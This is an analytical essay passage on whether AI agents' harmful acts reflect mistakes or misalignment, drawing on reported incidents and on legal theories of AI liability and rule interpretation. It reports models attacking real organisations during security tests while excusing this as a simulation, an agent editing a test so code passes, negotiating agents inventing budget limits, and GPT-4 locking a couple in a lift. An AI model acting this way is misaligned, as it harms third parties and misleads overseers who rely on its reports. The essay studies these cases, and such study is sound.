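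When researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. When the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every run within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This suggests that part of the problem was the lack of a way out of the task, which the testers could have provided.

### Where the three models belong

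These incidents fit, though awkwardly, in the table that separates reasonable readings from honest ones. The reading at issue is that the systems the model attacked were part of the exercise.

| | The model believed it | The model did not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable reading** | Mythos 5 and the research model, when they first reached the internet after a prompt had told them they were offline. | No model, on the published evidence. |
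| **Unreasonable reading** | Opus 4.7, which took a real company to be a participant. The research model, after its tests. Mythos 5, if it meant what it wrote. | Mythos 5, if it privately thought its targets were probably real. |

Mythos 5, like John Cheek, appears at the bottom of both columns because its sincerity is disputed. The models also move down the table as their runs continue, so a single verdict on a model's reading would hide the point at which it should have reconsidered.

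Biased reasoning is hard to place in the columns because a biased reader may sincerely believe the conclusion. Asking whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation leaves out why it believed this. If it reached the belief because the belief allowed it to continue, a sincere statement would not clear it. Shah and colleagues' trading system, which honestly believes in its own illegal trades, raises the same difficulty.

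Recklessness is hard to fit into them for a different reason. A reader who is 99% sure of something and one who is 75% sure would both go in the left-hand column, although the second has far more reason to stop and check. Anthropic also calls a model reckless if it continues without ever considering who might get hurt, which a court might call merely careless.

On the narrower definition of misalignment, which includes culpably disregarding what people want, Mythos 5 probably qualifies. It recognized the possible wrong early on, on its own, and then went ahead without properly checking. Opus 4.7 seems more to have made a bad mistake about permission, and the research model a bad mistake about the facts. Both descriptions leave some doubt, because each model's mistake favored continuing.

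### How the belief arose

If self-deception counts as misalignment only when the false belief arose in the wrong way, the models' training matters. Anthropic examined that training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found some likely contributors but no single cause.

Much of a model's training takes place in simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour because a website or application was fake. It was right that they were fake. A model with that experience might come to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, which would be an ordinary factual mistake. Believing that anything is acceptable in a simulation is worse, especially for a model that can't reliably recognise one.

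Researchers could separate habit from motive by setting a task that the model can finish only if its surroundings are real. A model with a fixed habit should still call them simulated, while one that believes whatever helps it finish should start finding reasons to think they are real. In most of the experiments Anthropic describes, the convenient conclusion is instead that the surroundings are simulated.

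Anthropic also reconsidered a choice it had made before releasing Mythos 5. It had prepared some training tasks that contained a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable and which did only slightly worse in alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

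That comparison supports Anthropic's explanation but doesn't isolate the original choice. The released version also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which may make a model less likely to ask whether a target is in scope.

Other models' behaviour gives a further reason to look for the cause in Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic placed several of its models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Most held back at least half the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But at the point in the research model's transcript where it began attacking neighbouring systems, Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 5 nearly always went ahead too, so something about that situation misled other models as well. These comparisons are rough because the models were continuing a transcript that another model had begun, and for only one turn.

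The diagnosis changed what needed fixing, because isolating the network properly would not have changed how the models reasoned, even though Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. In simulated coding and data-engineering jobs that a model could complete only by crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. The coding jobs give some reason to doubt this, although researchers had deliberately made them impossible to finish honestly.

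### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Mythos 5 was involved in another incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The Record reported that the institute accepted that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree," but still saw signs of potentially deceptive behaviour. AISI then investigated the security of its tests and the model's alignment separately. AISI (2026) explains that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

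Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These attacks are stronger evidence of knowing misconduct than most of what Anthropic found, because the model itself identified the harm, although only when asked. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

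In Anthropic's simulated recreation of a capture-the-flag test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, since a model's remark that it is in a simulation may be an unjustified excuse.

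Anthropic cautions that it relied heavily on language models to classify the answers and chains of thought, and that it could not check all the classifications by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. Its reruns began partway through a transcript, so some of the bad behaviour may have carried over from what the model had already done. In the longer reruns, another Claude model had to invent the responses of outside systems.

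The company still trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In September it varied the evidence, the question and the timing, and checked whether the answers changed in ways that an honest belief wouldn't. These checks make its trust less odd than it may seem after July, although its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

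Anthropic was also judging its own product both times, so it had an interest in the answer. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

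METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation by early December 2026. In October, it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which relied only on Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers had no access to the incident transcripts for it.

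## Could we judge an AI's conduct and leave its disposition alone?

Anthropic took six weeks to revise its first account of why its models had attacked real systems, and its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Few companies could afford to investigate that thoroughly every time an agent edits a test. It would be cheaper to set a standard of conduct for AI systems, make the people responsible for them pay when a system fails to meet it, and stop asking what the system knew or wanted.

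### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the legal case for this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many laws make liability depend on a state of mind, and in their view AI programs don't have intentions the way people do. They worry that a company could therefore replace its staff with a program, do the same harm, and escape liability because nobody involved had the required state of mind.

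Courts already have two ways of handling defendants whose thoughts are hard to discover or who, like corporations, have no single mind. They can ascribe an intention, for instance by treating people who know that a result is practically certain as if they had wanted it. Or they can hold a defendant to a standard of behaviour, such as reasonable care, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for recklessness or worse, the people who design, maintain and use a program would have to take reasonable care. Stricter duties would not change, so nobody could lower the standard by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

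Ayres and Balkin defend judging programs more strictly than people on the ground that the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats had at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the messages as threatening violence. Without that requirement, fear of a mistaken prosecution might keep people from saying things they have a right to say. A program has no such freedom and doesn't censor itself out of fear. This part of the argument would hold even if some AI systems turned out to have intentions.

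One of their examples is a chatbot that invents a list of crimes when someone asks what a particular person has done. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product, because it doesn't investigate its sources as a journalist would. Its designers should have chosen the training material carefully, filtered harmful output, tested the system and kept updating it as problems appeared. A user who publishes the list should check it first.

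In the dispute over the wrong invoices, a court following this approach would ask whether the seller had tested its agent for tampering with tests, and whether the company had reviewed the agent's changes before the release. It could answer both questions without knowing why the agent changed 110 to 100.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar result but keep the word "intent." They argue that courts have always used intent for practical purposes, such as deciding which promises are binding, who deserves blame and which risks call for extra care. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but the court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had looked serious. Gervais and Nay think a court can likewise treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making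 the AI a legal person or deciding whether it has a mind. Responsibility stays with the people who built or deployed it.

They suggest five factors for deciding when to do this: how much the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is.

Two experiments bear on the first two factors. In one, an agent had to build a small web service while its surroundings kept breaking, with missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. They regularly bluffed, for example by making up budget limits that were not in their instructions.

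Behaviour like this is hard to describe without mentioning goals, but it doesn't show whether the agent is misaligned or mistaken. An agent that sincerely thought the manager cared only about passing tests would pursue that goal as stubbornly as one that knew the manager wanted more than that. A negotiating agent told to minimize cost might think bluffing is part of the job.

The other three factors provide even less evidence about what the AI understood. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI's conduct as intentional more readily in healthcare or finance because the stakes are higher there. That may be good policy, but working in a hospital doesn't make an agent understand its instructions any better. They accept that their factors don't establish what is going on inside a system, and that the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. An engineer would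 therefore be misusing such a ruling by treating it as a diagnosis of the system.

### What a standard of conduct gets right

The case for ignoring motive is very strong when it comes to compensation. The company with the wrong invoices has lost money, and proving that the agent was defiant would not help recover it, because the agent has no money. Gervais and Nay point out that no court can meaningfully fine an AI or make it compensate anyone, so any loss ends up with its developer or deployer.

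Developers and users can also take many precautions without knowing which kind of failure to expect. If the agent needs approval to change a test file, a reviewer can catch a bad edit whether it comes from confusion or defiance.

Requiring victims to prove the cause would also reward developers for building systems that nobody understands. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that developers should not escape liability because the path from their system to the injury was new or obscure. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controls a system but can't explain what it did.

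The approach needs somebody to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question and replace. But sometimes nobody can identify such a person behind an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law themselves, which could reduce the harm they do but would not compensate anyone they still harmed.

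Even a court that ignores an AI's motives may need to know its tendencies. Gervais and Nay argue that developers may be reckless if they release a system into a dangerous setting knowing that it pursues goals in ways they can't fully control. Developers who deliberately avoid testing the system may be just as culpable. To decide such a case, a court would need evidence of how the system tends to behave and what its developer knew about it.

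The law on animals works similarly. Someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. A dog's owner is liable in the same way after learning that the dog is abnormally dangerous. The court considers what the dog tends to do and what its owner knew, but not whether the dog bites out of fear or aggression, which a trainer hired to stop the biting would want to know.

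### Decisions that depend on the cause

The engineer and the agent's developer are in the trainer's position and first have to decide whether a clearer prompt is enough. If the agent thought passing the tests was the whole job, a sentence explaining what the tests are for should correct the misunderstanding, and similar sentences should work elsewhere. If the agent knew that the manager wanted correct invoices, a ban on editing tests may close off only one shortcut, since the agent could still write the expected answers into the billing code. The ban may also stop working during a long job, as the reminder about scope did with Mythos 5.

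The developer then has to decide whether to retrain the agent, and how. A confused agent may need examples of tests that are right and code that is wrong. An agent that knowingly takes shortcuts may need training that rewards it for stopping and reporting that it can't finish. The wrong training could make the agent's behaviour worse. If the developer penalises the agent whenever a grader notices that it edited a test, a confused agent may learn to leave tests alone even when they are wrong. An agent that already knew its edits were wrong may learn to make edits the grader won't notice, much like the trading system that was penalised in training only when it got caught.

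The cause also affects where the engineer should expect trouble next. A problem caused by a misleading file name may never come up in payroll, but an agent that puts finishing a job above what its users want could well repeat the behavior there. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites evidence that training a model to behave badly in one context can make it show related traits much more widely. A single edited test is far weaker evidence of such traits than deliberate training, but the developer still has good reason to find out whether the behavior came from training and what else that training might have taught.

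A defender of conduct standards could answer that the engineer should just test the agent on payroll, and that if it does the work well, its reasons for editing the billing test hardly matter. This is often good advice, especially when mistakes do little harm and the trial resembles the real work. But ruling out rare failures takes many trials. An agent that spoils 1% of jobs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trial jobs without spoiling any. If the agent behaves better when it recognises a trial, more trials won't solve the problem, and the engineer needs some idea of what causes the failures to know where to look for them.

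### When the cause makes no difference

Some errors are so serious that the first response should be the same whatever caused them. If an agent deletes the payroll records, the engineer should cut off its access before investigating whether it misread a folder name. The longer-term remedy can also be the same whatever the cause, and a diagnosis is worth making only if it could change what someone does.

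Suppose the agent's developer can choose between two remedies, with invented prices. A clearer standard prompt costs $1,000 and solves the problem if the agent made a mistake, but if the agent is misaligned, it will go on to cause a $500,000 loss in some other way. Retraining costs $100,000 and works in either case. In the engineer's earlier figures, the probability of misalignment after an unreasonable reading was about 17%. The clearer prompt therefore has an expected cost of about $88,000, slightly less than retraining.

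The developer could first run the counterfactual test, which in those figures reduces the probability of misalignment to 6% if the edits stop and raises it to 75% if they continue. It would then choose the prompt after a good result and retraining after a bad one. The edits stop about 84% of the time, so the expected cost falls to:

0.84 × $32,000 + 0.16 × $100,000 ≈ $43,000

The test is worth up to about $45,000 to the developer.

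Now suppose the later loss would be $5 million. Even after a good test result, the remaining 6% chance of misalignment makes the expected cost of relying on the prompt about $313,000. The developer should therefore retrain whatever the test shows, and has no reason to buy the test. Severity can thus reduce the need for diagnosis, because the evidence would have to be much stronger before anyone could safely choose the cheaper remedy.

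However, the example assumes that the same kind of retraining works whatever the cause. If a confused agent and a defiant one need different training, the developer will still need the diagnosis after deciding to retrain.

### Working out what the instruction required

The rules for reading contracts are still useful to an engineer. Before she can explain why an agent departed from its instructions, she has to establish that it did. Suppose the company had just lowered the price from $110 to $100 and nobody had updated the test. Changing the test would have been part of the job, and there would be no unwelcome result to explain. The surrounding facts, the purpose of the request and the customs of the trade help settle this, as they do in a contract dispute.

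An agent can also do what its instructions required while believing that it is breaking them. If it thought the 110 was correct and changed it anyway to save effort, the manager got the right test by luck. The engineer would still learn something worrying about the agent from the harmless edit. The same problem arises with attempted crimes, where, as Gervais and Nay note, a person can have a criminal purpose even if circumstances make the crime impossible.

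### Making written principles less ambiguous

Legal methods can also help people write better instructions. He and colleagues tested this on the kind of written principles that developers use to train models. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic had published for Claude and collected 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Language models then judged whether the chatbot's side of a conversation complied with a rule.

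They measured disagreement among the interpreters by its *entropy*:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach judgement y. D is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. If eleven say yes and one says no, D is about 0.41.

The first experiment used five different models as interpreters. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The researchers then told the models how to read the five most disputed rules, using twelve strategies based on legal methods, such as keeping closely to the words or reading broadly in light of the rule's purpose. Without this guidance, the models showed the most disagreement, or nearly the most, on all five rules. How much a strategy helped depended on the rule. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions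 about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

The second experiment changed the rules themselves. A single model played twelve interpreters by applying each strategy in turn, while another model proposed new wording to bring their judgements closer together. He and colleagues again chose the five rules that caused the most disagreement, this time among the twelve simulated interpreters, and tested the new wording on conversations they had set aside.

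| What the rule originally required | What the new version required | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
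| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

These are large reductions for such small edits. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. But a duty to oppose torture is clearly more demanding than a duty not to promote it. A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but it is hard to say whether it opposes it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rules that are easier to satisfy in ordinary conversations. The twelve interpreters were also all one model following different instructions, so separate models or people might still disagree about the new versions.

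He and colleagues warn that interpreters may read a rule consistently and still miss what its author intended. For example, every interpreter might agree that an agent has complied with the release manager's request to "get the tests passing" once the tests pass, although the manager wanted more than that.

### Guiding an AI's own reading

An AI also needs some way to interpret instructions that nobody has clarified. He and colleagues describe an exchange in which GPT-4 played a lift controller that had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. GPT-4 had heard that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and when a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in the lift for their own safety.

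*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. A user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the best available room costs $1,000. The user may be going to the race, or may prefer a cheaper and equally good hotel in the next city. Boeglin suggests that contract law's default terms, implied terms and canons of interpretation could help the AI weigh the request against the user's past bookings and normal commercial practice. The AI could also ask the user, but the user won't always be available.

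Kolt and colleagues discuss an AI instructed to "respect privacy" whose user wants to know who owns some anonymous social media accounts. The AI could look at how people have resolved similar cases and consider what the privacy instruction was for. They also suggest borrowing from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf and sometimes requires them to ask for clarification. An AI trained to follow that rule might have asked the release manager about the test.

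Caputo compares AI models to judges, who give general principles a definite meaning by applying them to particular cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, he proposes ranking an AI's principles to settle which should prevail when they conflict, and having members of the public decide sample cases that show how each principle applies. A software company could do something similar on a small scale. Its examples might include an outdated test the agent should update, a correct test it should leave alone, and a doubtful one it should report.

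All these proposals would give an AI better guidance, but a developer would still have to investigate the AI's disposition to find out whether it had accepted that guidance. Kolt and colleagues warn that a system could learn to satisfy the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. They suggest that AI systems might need what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called an *internal point of view*, which means accepting a law as a standard for one's own conduct instead of merely trying to avoid punishment.

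### Clearer instructions and better evidence

Clearer instructions make that investigation easier because they rule out some innocent explanations. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 agents are misaligned and, using the engineer's earlier rates, that 40% of them and 10% of the other agents edit the billing test after the vague request. Then 20 of the 115 edits, or about 17%, come from misaligned agents.

Now suppose the manager writes, "Fix the billing code, and tell me if you think a test is wrong." The share of agents that edit the test falls to 20% among the misaligned and 1% among the rest. That makes about 20 edits, roughly half of them by misaligned agents. The clearer request has prevented most of the bad edits and made each remaining edit much stronger evidence of misalignment. But 40 of the 50 misaligned agents now leave the test alone, up from 30, so an agent that follows the request has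 done little to show that it can be trusted with payroll.
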